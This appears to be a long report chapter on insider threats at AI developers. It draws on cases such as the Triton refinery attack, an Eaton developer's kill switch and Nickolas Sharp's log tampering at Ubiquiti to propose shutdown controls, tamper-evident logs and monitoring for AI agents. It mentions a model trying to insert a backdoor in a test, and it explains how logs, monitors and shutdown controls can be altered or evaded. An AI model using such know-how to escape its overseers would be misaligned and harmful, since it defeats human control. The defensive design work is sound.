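Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, approach the question through personnel security, the practice of managing the risk from trusted staff. Paul Martin used to run the British government agency that advises on it. They divide its methods into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone, such as background checks, and those it applies afterwards, such as monitoring and confidential ways for colleagues to report concerns. They note that most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining. An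 AI agent may also turn against the organisation using it after deployment, because its developer updates it, its users rewrite its instructions, and outsiders may insert instructions into the material it reads. One thorough test, with no later checks, would miss such a change.

They also warn about access that builds up over time. Employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions, and an agent may likewise collect permissions as its users find new tasks for it. An agent that writes tests for a monitoring system in March and fixes its alert rules in June probably no longer needs all the access it had in March.

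A company doesn't have to settle whether models intend anything before it limits an agent's access, since companies already restrict what careless employees can reach, even though those employees have no bad intentions. Martin and Mercer themselves write that the language models of early 2025 did not deceive in the human sense, and that some apparent cases of AI insiders have simpler explanations.

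Vetting is a more serious problem. An agent has no criminal record or debts to check and no former employers to ask. It can take thousands of tests, which no job applicant would do, but it may behave differently at work. In a 2026 test, a model tried to insert a backdoor. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such results don't establish what a model will do once deployed. The same doubt applies to good results, so a clean test record is a poor reason to relax monitoring.

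Accountability also does not carry over from people to agents. ByteDance could dismiss Tian, report him to his university and take him to court. The prospect of this presumably deters some people, but it would not deter an agent. Someone at the company therefore has to be accountable for each agent's access, ideally the person who granted it rather than the engineer who started the task. Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because many of the usual remedies depend on the insider being a person.

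Most companies should first give agents their own accounts with limited permissions, as they have long done for other programs. A security engineer might say this makes the word "insider" unnecessary, but an agent chooses its own steps, while an ordinary program does the same few things every day, and a permission that is harmless for one task may be dangerous in another. Monitoring what the agent does with its permissions is closer to personnel security than to the usual management of program accounts. It is also easier to justify than watching employees, who have a right to some privacy.

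The comparison between agents and staff is weakest when the agents are copies of the same model. Such agents may share a blind spot, whereas two employees who review each other's work have different backgrounds and will often notice different mistakes. A second agent's approval can therefore add very little, just as Bybit's third approver added very little to the first two. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's output, which should help, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

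Coding agents' instructions need the same protection as Grok's. A company with 500 coding agents may give them all the same standing instructions, and an employee who can edit those instructions without anyone else's approval can redirect all 500 at once.

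## Triton and Eaton: the misuse of shutdown controls

If an employee has redirected 500 coding agents, the company needs to stop them, but an intruder or insider may have altered the shutdown mechanism. Two cases from outside AI show how shutdown controls can be used against a company. In 2017 intruders got into the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, apparently so they could make it fail in a real emergency. In 2019 a software developer at a US company planted his own switch, which locked out his colleagues when the company disabled his account.

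### What an industrial safety system does

A chemical plant's ordinary controllers run the process, for example by opening valves and adjusting temperatures. A separate safety system shuts the process down when it detects dangerous conditions. E&E News, which reconstructed the Saudi case from interviews and unpublished documents, compares the plant's Triconex safety equipment to a circuit breaker in a house. If enough of the devices detect a problem, they stop the plant without waiting for a person.

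Safety equipment often has several main processors and checks itself for faults. According to ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial security team, engineers design it to fail predictably so that they know the worst case in advance. The safety system doesn't run the process, so damaging it alone won't make a working plant malfunction. People are in danger when the process also goes wrong, either by accident or because the same attacker has tampered with it.

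### Two unexplained stops at Petro Rabigh

US prosecutors have not named the plant, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Part of the plant shut down on a Saturday in June 2017, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the French company that makes Triconex, tested the safety unit that had triggered the shutdown and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

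At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the investigators looked beyond the safety equipment and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from it. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned part of Petro Rabigh, then found the malware that became known as Triton. The intruders had reached the engineering workstations used to program the safety controllers and had compromised at least six controllers.

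Sources differ on how the intruders first got in. E&E News blames a badly configured firewall, while the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* says they used phishing. Both may be true, since the intruders were in the network for months.

The attackers seem to have stopped the plant by accident. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. According to Security Affairs, Mandiant, which investigated for the plant, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers inadvertently shut down operations while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Its investigators also said the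 attackers had enough access to stop the plant on purpose, Tripwire reports. The leader of Aramco's team said the worst case was an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

The plant was down for more than a week, and the intruders tried to keep their access. When the company introduced login codes, the intruders captured some by changing the phone numbers in its contact lists. They later got back into a file server and collected information on how the plant had responded to the incident. An organisation should therefore keep its incident response plans where its ordinary network accounts can't access them.

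Analysts told E&E News that the June investigation was a missed opportunity. The specialists had examined the device that stopped the plant, the obvious place to start, but not the machines that could change it. Most unexplained stops are probably ordinary faults, but a faulty attempt at tampering can look the same, so investigators should also check those machines before anyone restarts the system.

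### Sanctions and an indictment

FireEye, Mandiant's parent company, publicly linked the attack to a Russian state research institute, TsNIIKhM, in October 2018, but conceded that it had no specific evidence that the institute had developed Triton itself. The US government sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported, and later stated that TsNIIKhM had developed and deployed the malware.

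A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the government made the charges public on 24 March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Gladkikh and others hacked the refinery between May and September 2017 and caused both shutdowns. It also alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to enter their owner's computers. Two of the three charges carry up to 20 years in prison. No court had tested any of the charges when the department announced them.

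The Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's directors a week later, on 31 March, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware* (2022). There is also a $10 million reward for information leading to Gladkikh's capture.

### A key that blocks reprogramming

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch. Nobody can reprogram the controller over the network while the key is set to "run", so an engineer who wants to change it first has to turn the key to "program". *TRISIS*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the switch was in program mode during the attack. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against best practice. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the devices that someone had left in program mode.

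Keeping the key out of program mode is a simple defence, because an intruder in another country can't turn a key in a Saudi equipment room. Dragos says only that the attackers would have faced "a more difficult challenge" with the key in the right position, and it is wary of hindsight. ICS-CERT points out that plants change and engineers have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so the key can rarely stay in one position permanently. A busy engineer might leave it in program mode to save another walk to the cabinet.

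The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm looks better, since it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to check. The FBI also recommends that engineering workstations connect only to the safety network. This matters even when the key works as intended, because the controller has to accept changes from the workstation during a legitimate update. Turning the key back doesn't remove a change an intruder has already made. ICS-CERT found that once Triton was on a controller, an attacker on the safety network could keep altering it whatever the key's position. ICS-CERT considered none of its recommended measures a complete solution.

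US agencies were still giving the same advice about the switch nine years later. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), updated in July, describes attacks on industrial controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Some of the attackers' changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept some normal functions but overrode instructions that maintained safe conditions. CISA (2026) lists water, energy and local government among the sectors affected and reports disruption and financial losses.

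These attacks are a good argument for keeping control and shutdown systems separate. When the controller that runs a process also contains the logic for stopping it, an intruder needs to break into only one device to make the process unsafe and disable its shutdown. An AI agent has the same weakness if its only stop rule is in the code or instructions it runs on.

### When a fault should stop the process

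Under fail-safe design, a fault in the safety equipment stops the process. For example, electric power holds a fuel valve open, and a spring closes it if the power fails. This design protected Petro Rabigh in 2017, when the controllers responded to an unexplained fault by stopping the plant.

Dragos argues that breaking into a safety system doesn't make a plant dangerous as long as the system still fails safe. That is a lot to assume of a system that an attacker has successfully altered, since it may not register any fault. The US indictment alleges that the intruders designed Triton to let the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal. Fail-safe design therefore works well against breakdowns and clumsy tampering, but much less well against an attacker whose changes work.

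A developer could apply the principle to AI agents by letting them run only while they receive a regular signal from the monitoring system. If the monitoring system crashed, the agents would pause within a minute or so. By contrast, the contractors' chats continued during the eleven months that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off.

Stopping can also be harmful. A water treatment plant that shuts down safely may still leave a town without water, so the FBI advises operators of critical infrastructure to plan for keeping essential services running. If an AI agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records between databases, doctors may find that neither database is complete. And if agents stop automatically when their monitoring system fails, an attacker who can cause a fault in that system can halt every agent that depends on it.

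So the developer has to decide in advance on the safe state for each use. For a coding agent, it is usually a pause that preserves the work and the logs. For a system that handles emergency calls, it is more likely to be a handover to human staff or a simpler program, and the handover works only if people have practised it.

### A developer's own kill switch at Eaton

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. US prosecutors don't name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a local report that it was Eaton, a multinational power management company.

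According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and planted a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (Active Directory was the company's system of user accounts).

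The switch fired on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's account of the sentencing says it fired when the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop, but the department's earlier announcement, *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, says it fired when the company dismissed him. The first account fits better with the date, because Lu's job ended in October. Prosecutors put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Lu's lawyers argued that the damage was under $5,000, according to ZME Science.

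The investigation of the crashes led to Lu fairly quickly. ZME Science reports that the company traced the code to a machine that ran under his user ID and that only he could access. The kill switch was on the same machine. The authorities arrested and charged him in April 2021, and a jury convicted him on 7 March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025, almost six years after the lockout, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later, according to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio.

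Disabling a departing employee's account is standard security advice, and here it triggered the damage. The advice is still right, but administrators need a way to undo a lockout like this one, such as a couple of emergency accounts that don't depend on the ordinary login system. The company's live systems also shouldn't depend on a machine that only one employee can access, because no colleague can review what is on it.

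It can look for such dependencies by disabling an engineer's account for a day during planned leave, with someone standing by to restore it. Most of the dependencies this reveals will be innocent. For example, an AI monitoring system that runs under the account of the engineer who wrote it may stop working on that engineer's last day.

### Stops that fail and stops that nobody wanted

The intruders at Petro Rabigh apparently wanted to keep the plant from shutting down when it needed to, while Lu caused a needless shutdown. A developer has to guard against both, and measures against one often make the other more likely.

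Suppose three people at an AI developer have the power to stop a model. In an emergency, each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or failing to act. Each also has a 1 percent chance per year of trying to stop the model wrongly, whether by mistake, out of anger or because a thief is using their credentials. If these events are independent, the chances of a failed shutdown and of a wrongful one depend on how many of the three have to agree.

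| Who has to agree | Chance that a necessary stop fails | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Under the first rule, a necessary stop fails only if all three people fail to act (0.1³). Under the last, it fails if any one of them fails to act (1 − 0.9³). Two-person approval is a good rule for releasing software, but in this example it makes a failure to stop 28 times as likely as under the first rule.

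For most AI agents, a wrongful stop wastes some hours of work, while a failure to stop may do far more harm. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop them but require two people to restart them. The second approval also guards against restarting too early, as Petro Rabigh did in June. If a hospital depends on a model, a wrongful stop could be dangerous too, and the developer might reasonably choose a different rule.

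The figures are too optimistic if all three people rely on the same login system. A lockout like the one at Eaton would then block all three at once, whichever rule applied. At least one person should have another way to stop the model, such as physical access to the equipment that connects it to the network.

### Who can stop a model

Public examples from AI organisations only partly show how they would shut down an AI system. METR's setting for retiring old models only blocks new requests and doesn't halt an agent that is already running commands on a machine. OpenAI has been willing to withdraw an internal model even though this disrupted its own work. The 16 hours that xAI reported for Grok's faulty July update include both the time it took to notice the problem and the time it took to act.

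None of these examples shows who at OpenAI or xAI can stop a model without anyone else's help, how long a stop takes at night, or whether it also reaches copies that other companies host. None includes a rehearsal of an emergency stop either. A developer could publish all of this without helping an attacker much, by giving the number and roles of the people who can stop a model, the date of the last drill and the time it took. A law requiring a stop function would not by itself make developers publish those details.

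A useful drill would start without warning, exclude the engineers who built the control, and measure the time from the decision to shut down until the last agent has stopped. In a second drill, the developer could disconnect the monitoring system and check whether the agents pause, as they should under a fail-safe design. The developer needs to repeat both drills after each significant change to the control, because a successful test is weak evidence about software that someone has since altered.

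A developer can get some of the protection of a key kept in a cabinet by keeping a software shutdown control locked against changes except during a planned update. Unlocking it could require a physical device, like the one LiteLLM once used to approve its releases. The developer could also follow the FBI's advice on key switches and send an alert to another team for as long as the control remains unlocked.

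## Ubiquiti: an engineer who altered log retention

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment. In December 2020 he copied gigabytes of the company's confidential data and shortened how long it kept some of its logs. Ubiquiti then put him on the team dealing with the breach. Eaton could trace Davis Lu's code to a machine that only Lu could access, but Sharp was an administrator of the records that should have identified him.

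### The theft and the ransom demand

US prosecutors call Sharp's employer only "Company-1", but Pierson (2021) identified it as Ubiquiti when the FBI arrested him. Most of the detail comes from the prosecutors, whose account is better established than the untested allegations against SolarWinds because Sharp pleaded guilty.

Sharp had joined the company in August 2018 and administered its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he earned almost $250,000 a year and was interviewing for another job when he took the data. Slashdot's *Former Ubiquiti Dev Charged For Trying To Extort His Employer*, which reposts a BleepingComputer article, dates the thefts on AWS to 10 December and those on GitHub, where he copied hundreds of code repositories,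 to 21 and 22 December. He used his work credentials to take the data.

To hide his tracks, Sharp changed the retention policy for certain AWS logs so that the system automatically deleted entries after one day. This removed the incriminating entries along with the rest, so he didn't need to find and delete them himself. He also renamed files that recorded his sessions to make it look as if colleagues were responsible. The prosecutors counted these changes as damage to the company's computers.

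In January 2021, while helping to repair the breach, Sharp sent Ubiquiti an anonymous ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a remaining backdoor. The company refused, found and removed a second backdoor itself, and changed all its employees' credentials. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that three minutes before the deadline, Sharp broke off contact and sent a link to some of the stolen files.

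The FBI searched Sharp's home on 24 March. A few days later he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown intruder had gained full control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. Krebs on Security ran the story on 30 March, and Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20 percent over two days, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. Prosecutors blame Sharp's false stories for the whole loss, but some of it may have reflected worry about the breach itself, which was real.

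### How investigators identified him

Sharp connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* reports that a brief internet outage at his home exposed his real address during the theft. CyberScoop's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with stealing data, extorting employer* calls it a power outage. Records showed that he had bought the VPN in July 2020. When FBI agents confronted him with the purchase, he suggested that someone else had used his PayPal account.

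The outage was luck, but the decisive log entry may have survived because Sharp had no control over how long it was kept. The Record places the slip during the copying from GitHub, whereas the one-day retention setting applied to logs at AWS. Prosecutors did not specify in their announcements which log the entry came from. Sharp certainly had no control over the payment records.

Sharp pleaded guilty on 2 February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. The charges carried a combined maximum of 35 years in prison, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The plea agreement set a guideline range of 97 to 121 months, according to *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* (Lee, 2023). On 10 May the judge sentenced him to six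 years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

Sharp had asked for no prison time and called the theft an "unsanctioned security drill". Slashdot's *Ex-Ubiquiti Engineer Behind 'Breathtaking' Data Theft Gets 6-Year Prison Term* reports that the judge rejected this. Sharp had already admitted that he planned the theft for financial gain. He had also sent a ransom note and created false evidence against colleagues, which aren't normally part of a drill.

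### How long to keep a log

A log is useful only if it still exists when someone thinks to read it. The incidents in earlier sections went unnoticed for between five days and almost two years.

| Incident | First break-in or theft to discovery | 14 days of logs reach the start | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through Trivy | 5 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 11 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
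| METR's stolen credits | About 3 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdSec's copied code | Almost 4 months | No | No | Yes |
| SolarWinds | About 23 months | No | No | No |

With Sharp's one-day setting, every row would read "No".

Keeping full conversations with models in the log for years is expensive and creates a store of private material that someone could steal. The entries that matter most in a case like this, which record who changed which setting, are much smaller. If an AI developer's oversight tools produce 10,000 of these administrative entries a day at 500 bytes each, a year of them takes up less than two gigabytes. It seems sensible to keep these entries for at least a year and the conversations for a shorter time.

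The developer also has to protect the retention setting. Anyone could be allowed to lengthen the period, but shortening it needs the same safeguards as weakening an approval rule, with a delay of perhaps a week. Sharp's thefts were spread over 12 days, so a week's delay would have given a colleague time to ask why the AWS logs should be deleted so soon.

Others have destroyed logs more crudely. LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of individual runs. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in an indictment filed in January 2026 that two dismissed employees of a company that served US government customers deleted databases and event logs in February 2025, and that they asked an AI tool for help when they didn't know the right database commands. If so, a lack of technical skill is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of sabotage.

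### A suspect on the investigating team

Ubiquiti did not know that Sharp was the thief when it gave him a part in the response. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* reports that he was on the incident response team. There he could presumably learn what his colleagues had found and planned to do next. Sophos, a security company, thinks Ubiquiti suspected an inside job fairly early, since the FBI searched Sharp's home within about three months of the theft.

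The company understandably chose him, because after a theft from its cloud account a company wants people who know its systems well. The culprit had the same kind of knowledge, which the company publicly described in April 2021 as "intricate knowledge of our cloud infrastructure". Jia Tan was in the same position at xz, and Tian Keyu may have been at ByteDance.

The risk that the thief will join the investigation is higher than managers may expect. Suppose 20 engineers have the access that a thief used, and there is a one-in-five chance that the thief is one of them. If the company picks five of the 20 at random to investigate, the chance that the thief is on the team is 0.2 × 5/20, or 5 percent. In practice the chance is probably higher, because the company will pick the engineers who know the system best and a guilty engineer has a strong reason to volunteer.

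Excluding all 20 engineers from the repair would make it slow and probably worse. The company can have engineers who know the system repair it under supervision, while people who lacked the relevant access collect the evidence. The investigators' first task is to copy the logs to a place the 20 cannot reach and suspend all automatic deletion. They can question the engineers without telling them what the logs contain. If nobody outside the group understands the system, as may happen at a small company, the company will need an outside firm.

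This is easier to accept as a standing rule than as a case-by-case decision, because a rule that always excludes everyone with the relevant access doesn't imply that any particular engineer is under suspicion.

### Chaining the entries together

Even a log that nobody deletes can be changed afterwards, as Sharp's renamed files show. One defence is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. The formula is

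hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the function that computes fingerprints, and ‖ means that the system joins the two pieces of text together. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

In the following log, an administrator named Ana cuts the retention period for an AI monitoring system's alerts. She later edits the second entry to name her colleague Ben. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

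| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana logs in | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Ana (after the edit, Ben) cuts retention to one day | c27e | 5b19 |
| 3. Ben starts an evaluation | 80d4 | a16c |

If Ana changes only the name, anyone who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 5b19, while the log still shows c27e. She can replace c27e with 5b19, but the system calculated the third fingerprint from c27e, so the third is now wrong. Each correction makes the next fingerprint wrong, so she has to correct every later entry.

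But Ana can correct every later entry too, because the function H is public and a computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. The log then contains 3fa1, 5b19 and a16c, which are consistent with one another, so an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong with it.

The auditor needs one more piece of information, which is a fingerprint from before the edit. Suppose the system had sent 80d4 to an outside organisation as soon as it wrote the third entry. The organisation now asks for the fingerprint of entry 3, gets a16c, and knows that somebody has changed something in the first three entries. Ana can't fix this without persuading the outsider to forget a number. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents, so an AI developer can use a witness it would never allow to read its logs. (The system should add a random number to each entry, or the witness could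 guess a short entry and test the guess.)

How often the witness receives a fingerprint also matters. If the system sends one only at midnight, Ana has until then to edit that day's entries. Sending one every minute takes almost no computing resources.

### Copies that an administrator cannot delete

A witness can prove that log entries have changed or gone missing, but cannot restore them. With Sharp's one-day retention setting, the chain alone would have shown Ubiquiti that part of its record had disappeared, but Ubiquiti would have needed a copy of the missing entries to learn much about who had been using the account.

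Write-once storage allows new records to be added but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them until a fixed date. If Ubiquiti had locked its AWS logs this way on arrival, they would have been kept for their full period. However, some products let a senior administrator override the lock, so it can't protect the logs when that administrator is the suspect. The lock also prevents a company from correcting or deleting records stored by mistake. LiteLLM's spending logs, for example, could at one time expose users' credentials, and a company that had locked such logs could not have removed them until the lock expired.

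The copy should also have different administrators. The people who run the monitoring system can send entries to the second store but should not be able to read, change or delete them there, and those who run the second store should have no access to the monitoring system. An insider would then need an accomplice to alter both copies. Like SolarWinds's separate builds, this fails if one person can reassign everybody's permissions, so it helps to put the second store with a different provider, under a different owner.

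### Certificate Transparency

The largest public system built on these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google started so that outsiders could see every website certificate that certificate authorities issue. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that they have reached the genuine site, but an authority that makes a mistake or suffers a break-in may issue a site's certificate to someone who doesn't control the site. Different organisations run the logs, and the project's website has reported more than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013.

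Checking a chain that long from the beginning would take too long, so the logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree. They combine the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left at the top. Changing any entry changes the top fingerprint, just as it would change the last fingerprint in a chain. But proving that a log of about a million entries contains a particular entry requires only about 20 fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

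MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* describes a design in which a great many browsers act as witnesses, each keeping the last signed top fingerprint it saw from a log. When the log produces a new fingerprint, the browser asks for proof that the new log is the old one with entries added at the end. A log operator who had deleted or rewritten an entry could not supply that proof.

A dishonest operator might keep two versions of a log and show each to a different group. Each group would see a consistent history, and they would discover the fork only by comparing fingerprints. The older project page for Certificate Transparency says auditors can use log fingerprints to detect such forks, as well as back-dated entries. An AI developer with several witnesses should therefore let them compare fingerprints with each other.

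The logs make a false certificate visible but don't stop anyone from issuing one, so someone has to check them. Website owners can subscribe to a monitor, a service that tells them when a certificate for their site appears. An audit log at an AI company also needs a regular reader, who should not be one of its administrators.

### Events that never reach the log

All of these measures protect entries the system has already written, but none of them detects an event it never recorded. If Ana switches logging off for ten minutes, changes an alert rule and switches logging back on, the chain will be unbroken, the witness's check will pass, and the write-once copy will preserve a log that omits the change. The thief in the CrowdSec case used a token that left no trace in the logs the company could check, and chaining those logs would not have added one.

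Certificate Transparency reduces this problem by making unrecorded certificates less useful. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack evidence that a log has accepted them. An AI developer could similarly have the server that runs its monitoring system refuse both unapproved settings and any settings that lack proof that the separate log already holds them.

Where that isn't possible, the developer can compare two counts from different sources. If the company that hosts a model bills an evaluator for 10,000 requests and the evaluator's log contains 9,400, somebody should look for the other 600. METR got no bill for its stolen credits, so it had no second count to compare.

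The measures also fail to detect an entry that was false from the start. If someone uses a stolen token and the log records the wrong name, or a harness stores a wrong score, the chain protects the error like any other entry. If several administrators share one credential, even an accurate log cannot show which of them used it. It helps if the server that carries out an action writes the entry, instead of the laptop or agent that requested it, since that leaves fewer machines on which someone could falsify it. A chained log is good evidence that nobody has rewritten the record since the witness last saw it, but it doesn't show that the entries were true when written, so it can look more authoritative than it should.

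That narrower claim would still have been useful to Ubiquiti in March 2021, when an anonymous employee and the company gave conflicting accounts of the breach and investors had no way to tell which was right. A witness who could confirm that the company's logs were unaltered would have made its denial somewhat more credible. Such a witness would also help a genuine whistleblower at an AI company who reported that managers had edited the logs of a failed safety test.

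### Anthropic's planned records

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (version of 19 October 2026) aims for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all the company's critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. AI would analyse the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". One purpose is to make sure that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have not manipulated a model's training.

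Centralising the records should make patterns across several systems easier to notice, but it also lets whoever administers the central store damage all the records at once. The public roadmap does not specify who can alter or delete the records or shorten how long they are kept. The full version may, but Anthropic gives that only to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and redacts the public one partly to avoid helping attackers. Withholding technical details is reasonable, but Anthropic could publish how many people can shorten the retention period, and whether anyone outside the company holds the fingerprints, without revealing much that is sensitive.

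If an AI reads the records, it will probably be a Claude model, and some of the records will describe the work of Claude models. It should therefore be unable to change them, and it would be prudent to have people, or another company's model, check a sample of the entries it does not flag.

The roadmap also reports that Anthropic now signs all the text its models take in and produce on its internal systems, and that this has already caught one harmless fault. If the central records keep those signatures, an auditor can check that nobody changed a model's output before it was logged, which is one way an entry can be false from the start.

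Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. They would be well suited to be witnesses for its logs. The company could send them a fingerprint of the log every few minutes, and they could occasionally ask for proof that the current log extends the one they last saw. The evaluators would need to keep those fingerprints on machines that Anthropic's administrators do not control.

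## What security standards and laws require

Ubiquiti, LiteLLM and SolarWinds largely decided for themselves how to control their engineers. AI developers can draw on published security standards, and some laws now apply to them. Most of these standards and laws are meant mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. Several of their controls would also protect a monitoring system or evaluation harness from its own engineers, but usually only if the developer chooses to apply them to those systems.

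### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out a framework that several later documents build on. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways an attacker could steal weights. These include exposed credentials, altered third-party code, bribed employees, and recruits trained by a foreign state before they apply for a job. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and including the controls of the levels below it.

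| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff | Software | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Check a program's reputation before using it | Keep an access log |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Regular training and drills | Follow NIST's secure development guidance | Let staff add entries but not edit them |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks and an insider-threat programme | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Search for anomalies and check samples by hand |
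| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Stricter vetting and occasional integrity tests | SLSA Level 3 builds, and a 24-hour wait before changing code that reaches the weights | Use hardware that prevents editing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone | Use only software from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources | As level 4 |

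RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that meets level 2 is therefore not claiming protection against an engineer like Nickolas Sharp.

The level 3 and 4 controls are well suited to stopping an attack like the one on LiteLLM. RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass two-person approval, for example by forcing a change through. It recommends the 24-hour wait because an attacker who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. Two years later, LiteLLM's attacker needed about an hour and a half to get from overriding the restrictions to publishing an altered release. A wait would have given the company time to react, provided that the attacker couldn't also switch it off with the owner's stolen token.

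RAND is more cautious about SLSA, which it calls a benefit but "far from a guarantee", partly because the rating leaves out dependencies.

### Controls that stop theft but not tampering

RAND's report covers only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, not integrity. This affects which code counts as sensitive. RAND includes any code that can access the weights, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. A program that watches for attempts to copy the weights clearly qualifies. An evaluation harness probably doesn't, because a wrong score doesn't help anyone steal a model. A developer could therefore meet RAND's security level 4 and still let one engineer change the scorer without approval.

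One of RAND's most effective controls against theft, a limit on how much data can leave a secure environment, doesn't protect oversight tools. RAND suggests that researchers who need flexible access to the weights could work in such an environment and take out no more than one gigabyte a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief may need only a tenth of the data, but copying that much would still take more than eight years. An engineer can raise the threshold for an alert by sending only a few bytes into the system, and the limit applies only to data taken out.

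Another control transfers much better to oversight tools. At RAND's level 3, the company keeps a read-only reference copy of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares it with the software in use. RAND notes that a company could extend this check to the wider system. The comparison could have exposed the altered software that ByteDance's researchers reportedly found on one machine. It would have missed the backdoor in Orion, because a customer would have made the reference copy from the same altered release.

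### Keeping research methods secret

RAND's second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), extends the framework to research methods. It describes 44 ways an attacker could obtain the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and defines five corresponding levels.

A valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so many of the routes involve people rather than computers. The experts rated these routes highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main defence is compartmentalisation, limiting each person to the information they need. Insider-threat programmes and formal classification of information begin at level 3. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

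This report too is mainly about secrecy. Compartmentalisation has mixed effects on oversight tools. It limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen account, which would have helped LiteLLM, but it also means fewer people might notice something odd. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor in somebody else's software because he could inspect it. A developer that adopts the higher levels should therefore clear some people outside the monitoring team to read the team's code, settings and logs.

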